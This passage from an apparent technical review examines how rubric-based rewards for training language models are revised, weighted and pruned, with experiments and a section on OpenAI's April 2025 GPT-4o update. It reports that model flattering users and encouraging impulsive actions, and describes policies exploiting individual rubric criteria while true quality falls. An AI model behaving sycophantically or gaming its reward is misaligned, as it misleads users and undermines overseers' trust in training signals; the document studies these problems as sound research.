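| Training step | Criteria per rubric | Criteria with a concrete expected value | Criteria that are only short labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.5 | 10.1% | 20.9% |
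| 350 | 4.9 | 14.7% | 10.4% |
| 700 | 5.0 | 18.0% | 9.9% |

The rubrics became more specific without listing more criteria. These percentages exclude rubrics in an invalid format, which made up 27% of the total at step 50 and 10% at step 700, so the rubrics from the two steps are not quite comparable.

More specific criteria can also be less fair. One task was to find the largest possible area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48. By step 350, the rubric required the substitution $y = 24 - x$ and the formula $A = 24x - x^2$, so a response that correctly proved the answer another way could lose points. The rubric at step 700 instead required a valid method, a reason why the best rectangle is a square, and the answer of 144.

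### Replacing criteria that every response meets

A system that keeps revising its rubric may discard criteria that still work. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces a criterion only if all eight current responses get full marks on it. GPT-5.4 writes up to three replacements based on the remaining differences between the responses, and a grader scores the same eight responses on them. All other criteria keep their wording, scores and maximum points.

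In one experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model was trained to write video scripts. In one case, all eight scripts included everything the user had asked for. The replacement criterion was whether the story made causal sense. One script kept full marks because its ending explained the earlier clues. Another got zero because it revealed that its ghost was a fear of failure, which left the supernatural events unexplained.

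Replacements gave the eight scripts different scores in 78% of cases. In the rest, they were no more informative than the criteria they replaced. They worked best when GPT-5.4 had to target flaws. This version scored 75.8 out of 100, compared with 74.0 when the replacements described desirable qualities and 72.0 with fixed rubrics. A criterion about a flaw lets the policy fix it in any way, which may suit creative writing particularly well.

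GPT-5.4 also wrote the initial rubrics and assigned the final scores, so some of the gain could reflect its own preferences. However, Claude Sonnet 5 and human raters favoured the new scripts too in blind comparisons. The human raters were five computer science PhD students, who compared 60 pairs of scripts, with three ratings per pair. The majority preferred the version with replacements in 38 pairs and the version with fixed rubrics in 13, with no clear winner in nine.

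Tian and colleagues also tested a second version of RARE, which periodically revises one shared rubric for each type of video. To measure the effect of a revision, they made two copies of the policy at the same checkpoint, with the same optimiser state and order of data. They trained one with the old rubric and the other with the revised one. After five steps, the copy with the revised rubric scored 0.12 points higher on average, and after 20 steps it scored 0.79 points higher.

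This test provides the most direct evidence from any of these systems that a particular revision helped, since the rubric was the only planned difference between the copies. It covers three whole revisions, one per type of video, so it cannot show which of the changed criteria mattered. Tian and colleagues ran the test as an analysis, not as a condition for accepting a revision. Making it a condition would require extra training for each revision and a trusted measure of which copy is better, and that measure could have the same omissions as the old rubric.

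### Mixed results in other hands

Each team reports that its own method beats fixed rubrics. The methods often do worse when another team tests them:

- Ding and colleagues trained a 4B model with OnlineRubrics and got 8.0% on the hard HealthBench questions, far below the 27.8% from fixed expert rubrics. With an 8B model, the two were nearly level, at 37.7% and 38.3%.
- Tian and colleagues adapted DR Tulu's method to video scripts and got 70.4, compared with 72.0 for fixed rubrics.

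Neither comparison is conclusive. Researchers have more reason to tune their own method than a competing one, the OnlineRubrics figures come from single runs, and DR Tulu's method was designed for tasks that involve searching. Still, the two comparisons and the negligible gain from an untrained writer in Guan and colleagues' experiment together suggest that adding criteria during training does not automatically help. The benefit seems to depend on which criteria are added and how long they are kept.

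### What a new criterion has to pass

The systems vary widely in what they check before a new criterion can influence the policy.

| System | Writer | Check on a new criterion | Limit on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| OnlineRubrics | o3-mini | Merging of duplicates | Additions start afresh at each visit to a prompt |
| DR Tulu | GPT-4.1 | None before first use; afterwards, removal if all responses score the same | Fixed maximum number of additions |
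| EvoRubric | The policy | Six kinds of error; each set must separate responses and agree with the other sets | Ten stored additions per prompt |
| EvoRubrics | Adapter on the policy's base model | None on individual criteria; rewards shape the writer | New rubrics at each step |
| RARE (individual prompts) | GPT-5.4 | Valid format and scores | Number of criteria never changes |
| RACE | The policy | None on individual criteria; rewards shape the writer | New rubric at each visit to a prompt |

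Each of these methods adds a few criteria to its rubric, then replaces them or starts again, so no rubric grows without limit. This keeps grading manageable, but it is unclear what happens to the concerns that the old criteria covered.

The most common test is whether a criterion separates the current responses. This takes little compute, and a criterion that fails contributes nothing to a GRPO update anyway. But passing is weak evidence that a criterion is worth having, since "Uses bullet points" might also pass.

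Ranking criteria by how much they separate responses can favour trivial ones. DR Tulu keeps the added criteria whose scores have the highest standard deviation. Suppose four of eight responses use bullet points and one gives dangerous advice. If the two criteria have equal weights, the standard deviation is 0.50 for bullet points and 0.33 for dangerous advice. When the list is full, DR Tulu would drop the criterion about dangerous advice before the one about bullet points.

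RARE checks revisions to its shared rubrics slightly more broadly. A grader scores at least 12 representative scripts with the old and revised rubrics, and the system accepts the revision only if the new scores are not all equal and their average differs from the old average by no more than 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. This prevents sudden jumps in the reward, but a false or unwanted criterion could still pass.

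Only EvoRubric checks what each criterion says. Removing that check lowered the policy's score on a Chinese medical benchmark from 53.8 to 47.8, below the untrained model's 49.3. Three annotators experienced with medical rubrics audited the stored criteria for 20 prompts. The table shows the percentage they judged invalid after each pass over the training data.

| 8B policy | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 |
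|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the check | 1.1 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 5.1 |
| Without the check | 12.1 | 24.2 | 33.1 | 39.1 |

The check made a large difference, but errors still accumulated, and half of the invalid criteria remaining at the end conflicted with medical facts. The frozen model and the annotators agreed on 78.5% of decisions. Since few invalid criteria got through, many of the disagreements were probably about criteria that the model rejected but people would have accepted. Such an automatic check could discard an unusual but legitimate concern before anybody sees it.

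### Who decides what matters

The main objection to all these systems is that a language model proposes the concerns. People noticed problems with robots and chatbots because the behaviour bothered them. An extractor has no stake in the outcome and produces differences when instructed to find them. Similarly, the language models that Szymanski and colleagues tested mostly turned what was already in the outputs into requirements.

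OnlineRubrics requires every criterion to come from one of the two responses it compares. This discourages invented requirements, but if both responses to a medical question leave out the same warning, the comparison will not reveal the omission. DR Tulu can detect the omission when a search finds the warning.

Some results connect the proposed criteria to human judgement. OnlineRubrics improved scores on human-written criteria for new prompts. In the EvoRubric audit, people judged that 118 of the 157 criteria stored at the end were valid, distinct from one another and absent from the original rubric. This is the only study in which people examined the new criteria directly. They checked for errors but did not say whether patients or doctors would want those properties rewarded, or how much each should count.

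Human preferences between finished responses are less direct evidence, because a preference for a whole answer cannot show whether every criterion behind it was sensible. Annotators compared EvoRubric's answers to 50 medical prompts with those from the version in which an untrained model added criteria. They preferred EvoRubric's answer overall for 21 prompts and the other answer for 14, a difference that could easily be due to chance. EvoRubric's answers were much more concise and relevant but somewhat less complete.

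None of these studies had people approve criteria before they took effect. Approval could let people decide whether they want a property rewarded, which no automatic check does. It could also catch false criteria, but only if the reviewer knows the subject. Someone who knows little chemistry might approve the false claim that limewater reacts only with carbon dioxide. Reviewers would also need to be able to propose criteria, since approving a list doesn't add concerns that are missing from it.

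The number of new criteria makes them hard to review during training. OnlineRubrics writes about eight criteria per prompt, so three passes over 1,500 everyday prompts produce about 36,000. Reviewing them at 30 seconds each would take 300 hours, and training would have to pause in the meantime. Review is more practical in systems that store criteria, because reviewers could approve a criterion any time before its prompt comes up again.

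Shared rubrics would take people far less time to review. RARE's second version revised a six-criterion rubric five times for each of three types of video, so a person would read at most 90 criteria, which would take about 45 minutes at the same rate. This version scored 73.9, compared with 75.8 for the version that wrote replacements for individual prompts. The gap of about 2 points is a rough estimate of what developers might lose by using a rubric short enough for people to review, although nobody has yet tested how human approval would affect the result.

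## Overlapping features and the balance of weights

People could approve every new criterion and still end up with a bad rubric, because the effect of each criterion depends on the others. In the earlier example, response A (correct but long) beat response B (concise but wrong) on a rubric with "correct" at weight 6 and "concise" at weight 3. Suppose someone notices that the rubric ignores tone and adds "warm tone" at weight 2, and someone else later adds "friendly and encouraging", also at weight 2. If B meets both new criteria and A meets neither, B now wins by 7 to 6.

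| Rubric | A | B | Share of total weight on "correct" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, concise | 6/9 | 3/9 | 67% |
| With "warm tone" | 6/11 | 5/11 | 55% |
| With "friendly and encouraging" as well | 6/13 | 7/13 | 46% |

A wrong answer now scores higher than a right one, even though the weight of "correct" has not changed. If these were the only two responses, GRPO would give A an advantage of +1 before the last addition and −1 after it.

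The last addition counts warmth twice, so it earns 4 points instead of 2. But B would also have won if the fourth criterion had been an unrelated one that B met, such as "well organised". Several minor criteria would then have outweighed an essential one without any duplication, so removing duplicates would not have helped.

*Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each problem in rubrics with equal weights. In one, a response that gets the capital of France wrong outscores a correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing. In the other, a response about longer opening hours makes a recommendation that meets three overlapping criteria, so it outscores a more informative response that explains the benefits and drawbacks.

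### Weights that become unreadable

Double counting mainly affects weights that someone sets by hand. If a developer learns the weights from people's choices instead, the regression divides the credit between the overlapping features. The difficulty is that the data contain little information about how to divide it. In linear regression, the variance of an estimated weight is approximately

$$\text{Var}(\hat w_j) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n\, s_j^2}\cdot\frac{1}{1-R_j^2}$$

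where $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the judgements, $n$ is the number of examples, $s_j^2$ is the variance of feature $j$, and $R_j^2$ is the share of that variance that the other features can predict. With two features that correlate at 0.95, $R_j^2$ is 0.9025 and the last factor is 10.3. The developer would need about ten times as much data to estimate each weight as precisely as if the features were unrelated.

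Predictions can still be accurate. Suppose "warm" and "friendly" nearly always occur together, and people value the combination at 4 points. Weights of 2 and 2, 4 and 0, or 5 and −1 all fit, but anyone who read the last pair would conclude that people dislike friendliness. The choice of weights also matters once training produces responses that are warm without being friendly. Those responses would earn 2, 4 or 5 points, depending on which weights the regression found.

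Correlations this high occur in real data. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), a dataset in which people rated responses on several attributes, correctness and overall helpfulness correlate at 0.943. A reward that used both as features would have a variance factor of about 9, compared with 3.7 in the previous version of the dataset, where the correlation was 0.853. Developers can collect examples in which the two features differ, or they can use fewer features. Movva and colleagues limited WIMHF to 32 features, partly to avoid redundancy.

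### Removing duplicates

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) suggests identifying duplicates by imagining the rubric without a given criterion. The criterion is redundant if removing it would change only the allocation of points, not what the rubric evaluates. By this test, "friendly and encouraging" is redundant. A rubric can still include a criterion that is a prerequisite for another. For example, it can sensibly check both that a program's output is valid JSON, a common data format, and that it contains the required fields, even though the output must be valid before it can contain them.

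Language models can apply such definitions automatically. *CriterAlign* (2026) prompts a model to mark a new criterion as redundant if an existing one covers at least 70% of its meaning. Nobody can measure 70% of a meaning, so the threshold leaves the decision to the model. The prompt also treats narrower versions of existing criteria as redundant, which could be a serious problem for a vocabulary that is supposed to grow. If a response with a dangerous insulin dose scores well on "gives safe advice", someone will probably want to add a criterion about insulin doses, which this rule would reject.

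*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that filters out duplicates as a rubric grows. If more than two of eight sample responses meet a criterion, a language model splits it into narrower ones. The system then discards any new criterion that overlaps substantially with the existing list or favours a weaker model's responses over a stronger model's. The average rubric grows from about 7 criteria to 20.

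They tested the rubrics on 350 pairs from JudgeBench, a benchmark in which one answer in each pair is objectively correct. With equal weights, GPT-4o chose the correct answer 70.0% of the time, compared with 66.8% when a language model wrote all the criteria at once after seeing sample responses. The comparison tests the whole procedure, so it doesn't show how much the duplicate filter contributed.

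Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Voices, One Reward*, argue against merging similar criteria. They have a language model write criteria in five roles: user, domain expert, educator, AI researcher and linguist. They then delete only exact duplicates. They reason that when similar criteria are written independently in several roles, the repetition can be a sign of importance, and merging the criteria would weaken that signal.

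One of their examples is a request to analyse every company on the NASDAQ. One criterion rewards a response for acknowledging that covering every company is impractical, and another for acknowledging that the request is too broad. Each has a weight of 3, so the same admission earns 6 of the 25 points. That emphasis seems reasonable, since no single response could fulfil the request.

When Fu and colleagues had a language model consolidate the criteria, accuracy fell by 5 to 15 points on RewardBench 2 and by 8 to 14.6 points on JudgeBench. They also told the model to remove criteria that conflicted with each other, so merging may not be the only cause of these large drops. Repetition is also weaker evidence of a criterion's importance than it seems, because one language model plays all five roles and the repetition could just as easily reflect that model's tendencies.

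Developers who think the repetition reflects the right emphasis could merge the two NASDAQ criteria into one with a weight of 6. This would make the emphasis clear to anyone reading the rubric and, if the grader is consistent, leave the scores unchanged. However, it would lose the second grade, which helps average out some of the grader's errors.

### Adjusting the weights

Some overlap will survive any filter, so Shen and colleagues also reduce the weights of correlated criteria. They use

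$$w = \Sigma^{-1/2}\,\mathbf{1}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the criteria's scores and $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. If every criterion has a variance of 1, a criterion that is unrelated to the others keeps a weight of 1, while two that correlate at 0.95 get 0.72 each. Together the pair counts 1.43 times instead of twice, so the method reduces double counting without eliminating it.

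These weights raised accuracy on JudgeBench from 70.0% to 73.3%. Weights chosen by a language model gave 72.4%, a difference of only about three pairs. The adjustment mattered more when Shen and colleagues ran the search for new criteria longer. Accuracy then fell to 66.3% with equal weights and 67.1% with the language model's weights, but was still 73.1% with the adjusted ones. This is some evidence that correlation becomes a bigger problem as the number of criteria grows.

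Adjusting for correlation does not make correctness count for more than tone. To do that, Yang, Pan and colleagues have a language model compare the importance of every pair of criteria, once in each order. If both comparisons favour the same criterion, it should get $\alpha$ times the weight of the other. Otherwise the two should have equal weights. The method calculates the weights that best fit these ratios, and repeats the comparisons if they contradict one another too much.

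Suppose $\alpha$ is 3, "correct" wins all its comparisons and the other criteria tie. With "correct", "concise" and "warm tone", the weights have the ratio 3:1:1, so A beats B 0.6 to 0.4. Adding "friendly and encouraging" changes the ratio to 3:1:1:1, and A and B tie at 0.5. One more criterion about warmth would put B ahead. The comparisons show which criteria are minor, but each duplicate still gets its own weight.

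Yang, Pan and colleagues tested their weights on six sets of preference pairs, keeping the criteria and grades the same for every method. Accuracy was 1.3 to 4.2 points higher than with equal weights, and 0.2 to 1.8 points higher than with Shen and colleagues' weights. They selected $\alpha$ separately for each benchmark, which probably inflates their results a little. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with their weights had a length-adjusted win rate of 23.5% on AlpacaEval, compared with 19.1% for equal weights and 20.4% for the correlation-adjusted weights.

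The number of comparisons rises quickly as a rubric grows, with 20 criteria requiring 380 per round. Yang, Pan and colleagues also acknowledge that a language model may not know enough to judge the importance of criteria in fields such as healthcare.

### Criteria that depend on other criteria

Criteria can also be related without being duplicates. Credit for using evidence means little if the facts are wrong, and a penalty for leaving out a medical disclaimer should apply only if the response gives medical advice. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, represent such dependencies as a graph, which a language model draws for each rubric before training. Their method, GEAR, discounts a criterion's grade when the criteria it depends on fail:

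$$\hat q_i = p_i \prod_{j}\big(\hat q_j + (1-\hat q_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\big)$$

Here $p_i$ is the grade for criterion $i$, between 0 and 1, and the product covers each criterion $j$ that $i$ depends on. The factor $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of credit for $i$ that remains if $j$ fails. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 if $j$ determines whether $i$ applies. The reward is the weighted sum of the discounted grades $\hat q_i$, divided by the total positive weight.

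If the graph makes "correct" a strong prerequisite for both warmth criteria, B's warmth earns 0.8 points instead of 4, and A wins 6/13 to 3.8/13 even though the rubric still contains the duplicate. Whether credit for tone should depend on correctness is a value judgment, and the graph makes it explicit.

Lv and colleagues trained two models with each method and averaged the results over three runs and three benchmarks that cover medicine, writing and law. In the table, "strict gating" means withholding all credit whenever a prerequisite fails.

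| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Strict gating | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Plain sum, with conditions written into the criteria | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Strict gating did worse than ignoring the dependencies, probably because one mistaken grade could remove credit that a response deserved. Writing the conditions into the criteria achieved about half of GEAR's gain. This may be the better option when people need to read the rubric, because the score is still a simple sum.

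GEAR also removes some legitimate credit. In human-labelled cases, it kept 65% of the credit that dependent criteria deserved, compared with 23% for strict gating. Human annotators accepted 91.7% of a sample of 180 links in the graphs, but the audit did not cover missing links. Each new criterion would also need links, and if the language model omitted them, the criterion would count in full even when its prerequisites failed.

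### Rubric Dropout

A different approach is to keep changing which criteria count, so that a policy cannot rely on any one of them. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves a random fraction $f$ of the criteria out of the reward at each training step. All responses to the same prompt are scored on the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable. Evaluation uses the full rubric.

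Dropping one criterion at random from the four-criterion rubric has a surprisingly large effect.

| Criterion dropped | A's points | B's points | A's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 7 | −1 |
| Correct | 0 | 7 | −1 |
| Concise | 6 | 4 | +1 |
| Warm tone | 6 | 5 | +1 |
| Friendly and encouraging | 6 | 5 | +1 |

A's average advantage rises from −1 with the full rubric to +0.5 with dropout. With only two responses, the size of a lead doesn't affect the advantages in GRPO, so B's occasional lead of 7 counts the same as A's lead of 1. But whenever dropout removes "correct", training rewards the wrong answer. Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest exempting criteria that must always count from dropout, but they have not tested this.

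They also calculate what dropout does to a response's lead over the group average, before GRPO rescales it. Let $u$ be the lead with the full rubric, and $\delta_k$ the amount by which the response's grade on criterion $k$ exceeds the average. If each criterion drops out independently with probability $f$, the lead has

$$\text{mean} = (1-f)\,u, \qquad \text{variance} = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

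A 6-point lead from a single criterion has variance $36f(1-f)$, while the same lead spread over six criteria has variance $6f(1-f)$. Dropout therefore makes progress noisier for policies that exploit one criterion than for policies that improve broadly. The researchers present this as an intuition, not as an established explanation of their results.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the effect of dropout. One medical rubric from Yang, Guo and colleagues concerns nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation that is common in small children. Three of its criteria reward statements that the injury becomes rare in older children, and one of these requires a section titled "Upper Age Limit". With a drop rate of 0.3, independent dropout removes all three with a probability of only $0.3^3 = 0.027$. Otherwise, at least one of them still rewards much the same statement. They therefore group criteria with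 similar wording into blocks before training and drop each block as a unit, which removes the shared requirement with a probability of 0.3.

To test both versions, they trained models on medical rubrics that averaged about 30 criteria and science rubrics that averaged about 27. GPT-4o mini graded the training responses, while the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 periodically graded answers to separate benchmark questions. Without dropout, the stronger grader's score for the 8B medical model peaked at 31.2% and then declined, although the training grader's score kept rising. The table gives the stronger grader's average score late in training. The last column shows how much higher the score was with blocks than with independent dropout, both at a rate of about 50%.

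| Model and subject | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout | Gain from blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | +0.8 |
| 4B, medical | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | +2.8 |
| 1.7B, medical | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | +1.9 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 | +1.5 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 | +1.8 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 | +2.2 |

Dropout helped most in science, but it only slowed the decline. The 8B science model lost 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with 50% dropout. In the medical test, dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because too few remained to cover what mattered.

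Every figure comes from a single run except those for the 4B medical model, which the researchers trained twice with each kind of dropout. Independent dropout scored 26.2 and then 23.1, while block dropout scored 25.1 and then 25.9. The +2.8 in the table compares the later runs; the earlier runs would give −1.1. Repeating the independent dropout run changed its score by about 3 points, so the gains from blocks could partly be chance, but all six comparisons in the table favour blocks, which is encouraging.

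Yang, Guo and colleagues also tried a version of POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria that separate the current responses. It scored 27.0 in the 8B medical test, below the 28.2 for no intervention. This result also comes from a single run, but it is a reason to be wary of DR Tulu's practice of keeping the criteria whose scores vary most. A criterion may separate responses because the model exploits it in only some of them.

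### Equal weights with unequal effects

A stated weight may not match a criterion's actual influence, because graders recognise some properties more reliably than others. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, define a criterion's reward gain as

$$\Delta_k = m_k - u_k$$

where $m_k$ is the grader's average score for responses that really meet criterion $k$, and $u_k$ is the average for those that don't. The criterion's effective weight is $w_k\Delta_k$. For yes-or-no grades, the gain is the rate at which the grader gives credit correctly minus the rate at which it gives credit wrongly. Suppose a grader is good at judging length and tone but often misjudges facts.

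| Criterion | Stated weight | Credit when met | Credit when not met | Gain | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 6 | 80% | 40% | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Concise | 3 | 95% | 5% | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Warm tone | 2 | 95% | 5% | 0.9 | 1.8 |

On average, B now beats A by 2.1 points, without any duplicate criterion.

Fan and colleagues measured the imbalance on PointRubric, a dataset with a true label for each criterion. They used continuous scores based on how much more likely a grader was to answer "yes" than "no". With the small model Mistral-7B as grader, the gains had a mean of 22.0 and a standard deviation of about 9.3. A criterion one standard deviation above the mean therefore has about 2.5 times the influence of one equally far below it.

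Rescaling the scores to give every criterion the same gain made the results worse when Fan and colleagues tried it using the true labels, which would not be available in ordinary training. The share of response groups in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because rescaling also magnifies noise. If one criterion has a gain of 20 and typical noise of 4, dividing by the gain reduces the noise to 0.2. If another has a gain of 2 and noise of 2, its noise becomes 1, five times as large.

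They had more success with clipping. Their method finds typical low and high scores among the current responses, then limits all scores to that range so that no single extreme score can decide the ranking. This raised the share of correctly ordered groups to 77.2%. When they trained Mistral-7B on clipped scores, it averaged 52.2 on a writing benchmark over three runs, compared with 45.8 for unclipped scores and 43.3 before training.

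Fan and colleagues also report that the dataset's official importance weights were unreliable, because they made rankings worse in four of ten tests and left two unchanged. But the correct order in these tests depends only on how many criteria each response meets, so B's concise and warm answer ranks above A's correct one. The tests therefore cannot show whether importance weights reflect what people want.

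### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A change in the balance of reward signals appears to have contributed to a failure in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please users. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models with several weighted reward signals for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It notes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

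OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each of the changes, which also involved memory and fresher data, "may have played a part" in the sycophancy. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI did not publish the weights or the results of training without the new signal, so outsiders cannot tell how much that signal contributed.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, it changed the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) to limit the harm. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

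Each change had looked beneficial individually, and OpenAI had also tested the combined model before release. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of those required for deployment measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Such trials track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, and the new reward signal used the same kind of feedback, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery could do well on both.

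Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, though they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive user results, and later said this was "the wrong call".

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its deployment process and consider blocking launches over problems with behaviour or personality, even when the evidence is qualitative and user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models before release, and announce even subtle updates and their known limitations. These measures should make a similar failure easier to catch before release, but they don't include a new method for setting the weights of reward signals.

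## Forgetting old concerns when new ones are added

OpenAI believes the GPT-4o update weakened an older reward signal that was still in use. An old concern can also disappear entirely when developers add a new one. Suppose a robot has learned to keep a cup away from laptops, and its owner then teaches it to move slowly. If it later carries the cup over a laptop, the mistake has three possible explanations, and each needs a different fix.

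| What went wrong | How to check |
|---|---|
| Training on the new preferences overwrote what the reward model had learned about laptops | Score old examples again and see whether their ranking has changed |
| Someone removed the laptop feature from the list | Compare the list with earlier versions |
| The reward still penalises the laptop, but the policy no longer avoids it | Run the robot near a laptop and score its behaviour with the old reward |

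### Overwriting the reward model

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier learning when a network trains on new data. A monolithic reward model is vulnerable to it because the same weights produce every score. Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025) show this in *FLoRA* with a simulated robot arm that had learned to close a drawer. They fine-tuned its reward model on 200 preferences for closing the drawer from the right. The fine-tuned model gave high scores to only a narrow range of situations. A policy trained on it learned to avoid the left side, but could end up pushing the table instead of the drawer.

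Their method, FLoRA, freezes the original weights $\psi_0$ and adds a small correction to each hidden layer:

$$h = \psi_0\, c + \psi_B \psi_A\, c$$

Here $c$ is the layer's input and $h$ is its output. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, $\psi_0$ contains 65,536 weights. The matrices $\psi_B$ and $\psi_A$ share an inner dimension of 16, so together they contain only 8,192 weights. With fewer weights to adjust, the model has fewer ways to fit the new preferences by changing unrelated scores. $\psi_B$ starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the old reward.

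The table compares FLoRA with ordinary fine-tuning after 200 preferences. Higher numbers are better, and each is an average over five runs.

| Simulated task | Original task, fine-tuning | Original task, FLoRA | New preference, fine-tuning | New preference, FLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | 2971 | 3576 | −18 | −94 |
| Press a button | 210 | 1044 | −22 | −13 |
| Press a button behind a wall | 393 | 1134 | −18 | −14 |

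FLoRA preserved much more of the original score than fine-tuning did on the two button tasks. On the drawer task, the difference in the original score was within the noise, and FLoRA satisfied the new preference less well. With 400 preferences, FLoRA did better than fine-tuning on both measures for the drawer task.

Marta and colleagues also trained Spot, the legged robot, to follow a person while staying on one side. In 20 real trials per method, Spot got within half a metre of its goal 65% of the time with FLoRA and 10% with fine-tuning. Its average distance from the goal was almost the same, at 0.59 and 0.61 metres, so many of the failures with fine-tuning may have been near misses. The preferences in all these tests, including the tests on real robots, came from a formula.

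FLoRA limits forgetting but does not rule it out, because the correction still changes the scores. However, the original weights stay unchanged, so a developer can recover the old reward by removing the correction.

### Projecting out the conflict

Another approach lets all the weights change but alters any update that would damage old knowledge. *HPSv3++* (2026) uses it to extend HPSv3, a reward model for AI-generated images, to images from a newer generator. At each training step, the method computes two gradients: $g_{\text{new}}$ from a batch of new preference pairs and $g_{\text{ref}}$ from a batch of old ones. Training moves the weights in the direction opposite to the gradient, which reduces the loss. If the two gradients have a positive dot product, the new update should also reduce the old loss, so it goes ahead unchanged. Otherwise, the method replaces $g_{\text{new}}$ with

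$$g_{\text{proj}} = g_{\text{new}} + c\, g_{\text{ref}}, \qquad c = -\frac{g_{\text{ref}}\cdot g_{\text{new}}}{\|g_{\text{ref}}\|^2}$$

This removes the part of the new gradient that conflicts with the old one. For example, if a model has two weights, with $g_{\text{new}} = (1, -3)$ and $g_{\text{ref}} = (1, 1)$, the dot product is −2 and $\|g_{\text{ref}}\|^2$ is 2, so $c$ is 1. The formula adds $(1, 1)$ to the new gradient and gives $(2, -2)$. The table shows the approximate effect of each update with a step size of 0.1.

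| Gradient used | Change in old loss | Change in new loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original, (1, −3) | +0.2 | −1.0 |
| Projected, (2, −2) | 0 | −0.8 |

The projected update keeps 80% of the improvement on the new data and, to a first approximation, does no harm to the old.

The protection is weaker in practice. The approximation holds only for small steps, and each old batch is a small sample of the old data. The gradient $g_{\text{ref}}$ is also an average over that batch, so a rare concern can get worse while the average stays the same. *HPSv3++* also uses AdamW, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight, so the actual change may not be exactly perpendicular to $g_{\text{ref}}$.

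After this stage of training, accuracy on the old test fell slightly, from 77.6% to 76.5%. On new images, accuracy rose from 67.2% to 74.7% for judgements of visual quality and from 67.4% to 79.8% for judgements of how well the image followed the prompt. These gains outweigh the loss, but the experiment did not include ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, so we can't tell how much of the old accuracy the projection preserved. A later stage raised accuracy on the old test to 86.7%, but it also added new training data and changed the model's design.

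The method needs old preference pairs at every step, and *HPSv3++* had 285,000 of them. FLoRA needs no old pairs, so a developer who has only the finished reward model can still use it.

### What separate features protect

A modular reward model can add a new feature without overwriting old ones. FERL, for example, stores each feature in its own network, so teaching "move slowly" cannot alter the network for "distance from laptop". If the new feature's weight starts at zero, every score also stays the same until that weight changes.

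Old features lose this protection if they share a backbone with new ones, meaning a network whose output they all use. Training the backbone for a new feature changes the input to every old one, so the small network that computes "correctness" could produce different scores even if it is frozen. Written criteria similarly depend on the grader, because a new grader may interpret the same rubric differently.

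Refitting the weights can also cause forgetting. Suppose a reward gives "correct" a weight of 6, and a developer wants to add "warm tone". To isolate the effect of tone, the developer collects preference pairs in which both responses are correct. These pairs contain no information about how much correctness matters, because the responses never differ on it. If training starts from the old weights and nothing else pushes on them, the weight of "correct" stays at 6. If training starts from zero, the weight stays at zero, and if training includes the common penalty on large weights, the weight drifts towards zero. In these last two cases, the feature is intact but has little or no effect on the reward.

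A developer can prevent forgetting by holding the old weights fixed while fitting the new weight, or by including old pairs in which correctness differs. Fixing the old weights has a drawback, because the new feature may overlap with an old one whose weight should fall.

### Retiring a criterion that still matters

The reward can also lose a concern when a person or program removes it from the list. Systems such as RARE deliberately remove criteria that are saturated, which reduces grading work without changing the current GRPO update.

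Dropping a criterion that every response meets can be a mistake, since the responses may meet it because the policy has been rewarded for meeting it. Suppose a medical rubric has "gives a safe insulin dose" at weight 6 and "concise" at weight 3. All eight responses give safe doses, so the system drops the first criterion. Later, the policy produces seven safe but long responses and one short, dangerous response, which scores highest because "concise" is the only criterion left.

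| Rubric | Each safe response | Dangerous response | Advantage of dangerous response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both criteria | 6/9 | 3/9 | −2.65 |
| "Concise" only | 0/3 | 3/3 | +2.65 |

The dropped criterion had no effect while every response met it, but it would have reversed this update. Researchers do not seem to have tested how often policies return to violating a criterion after it is dropped, so the size of the risk is unknown. The risk is probably largest when violating the old criterion makes a remaining one easier to meet. For example, leaving out safety information can make it easier to meet a criterion for brevity.

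### Criteria that can go dormant and return

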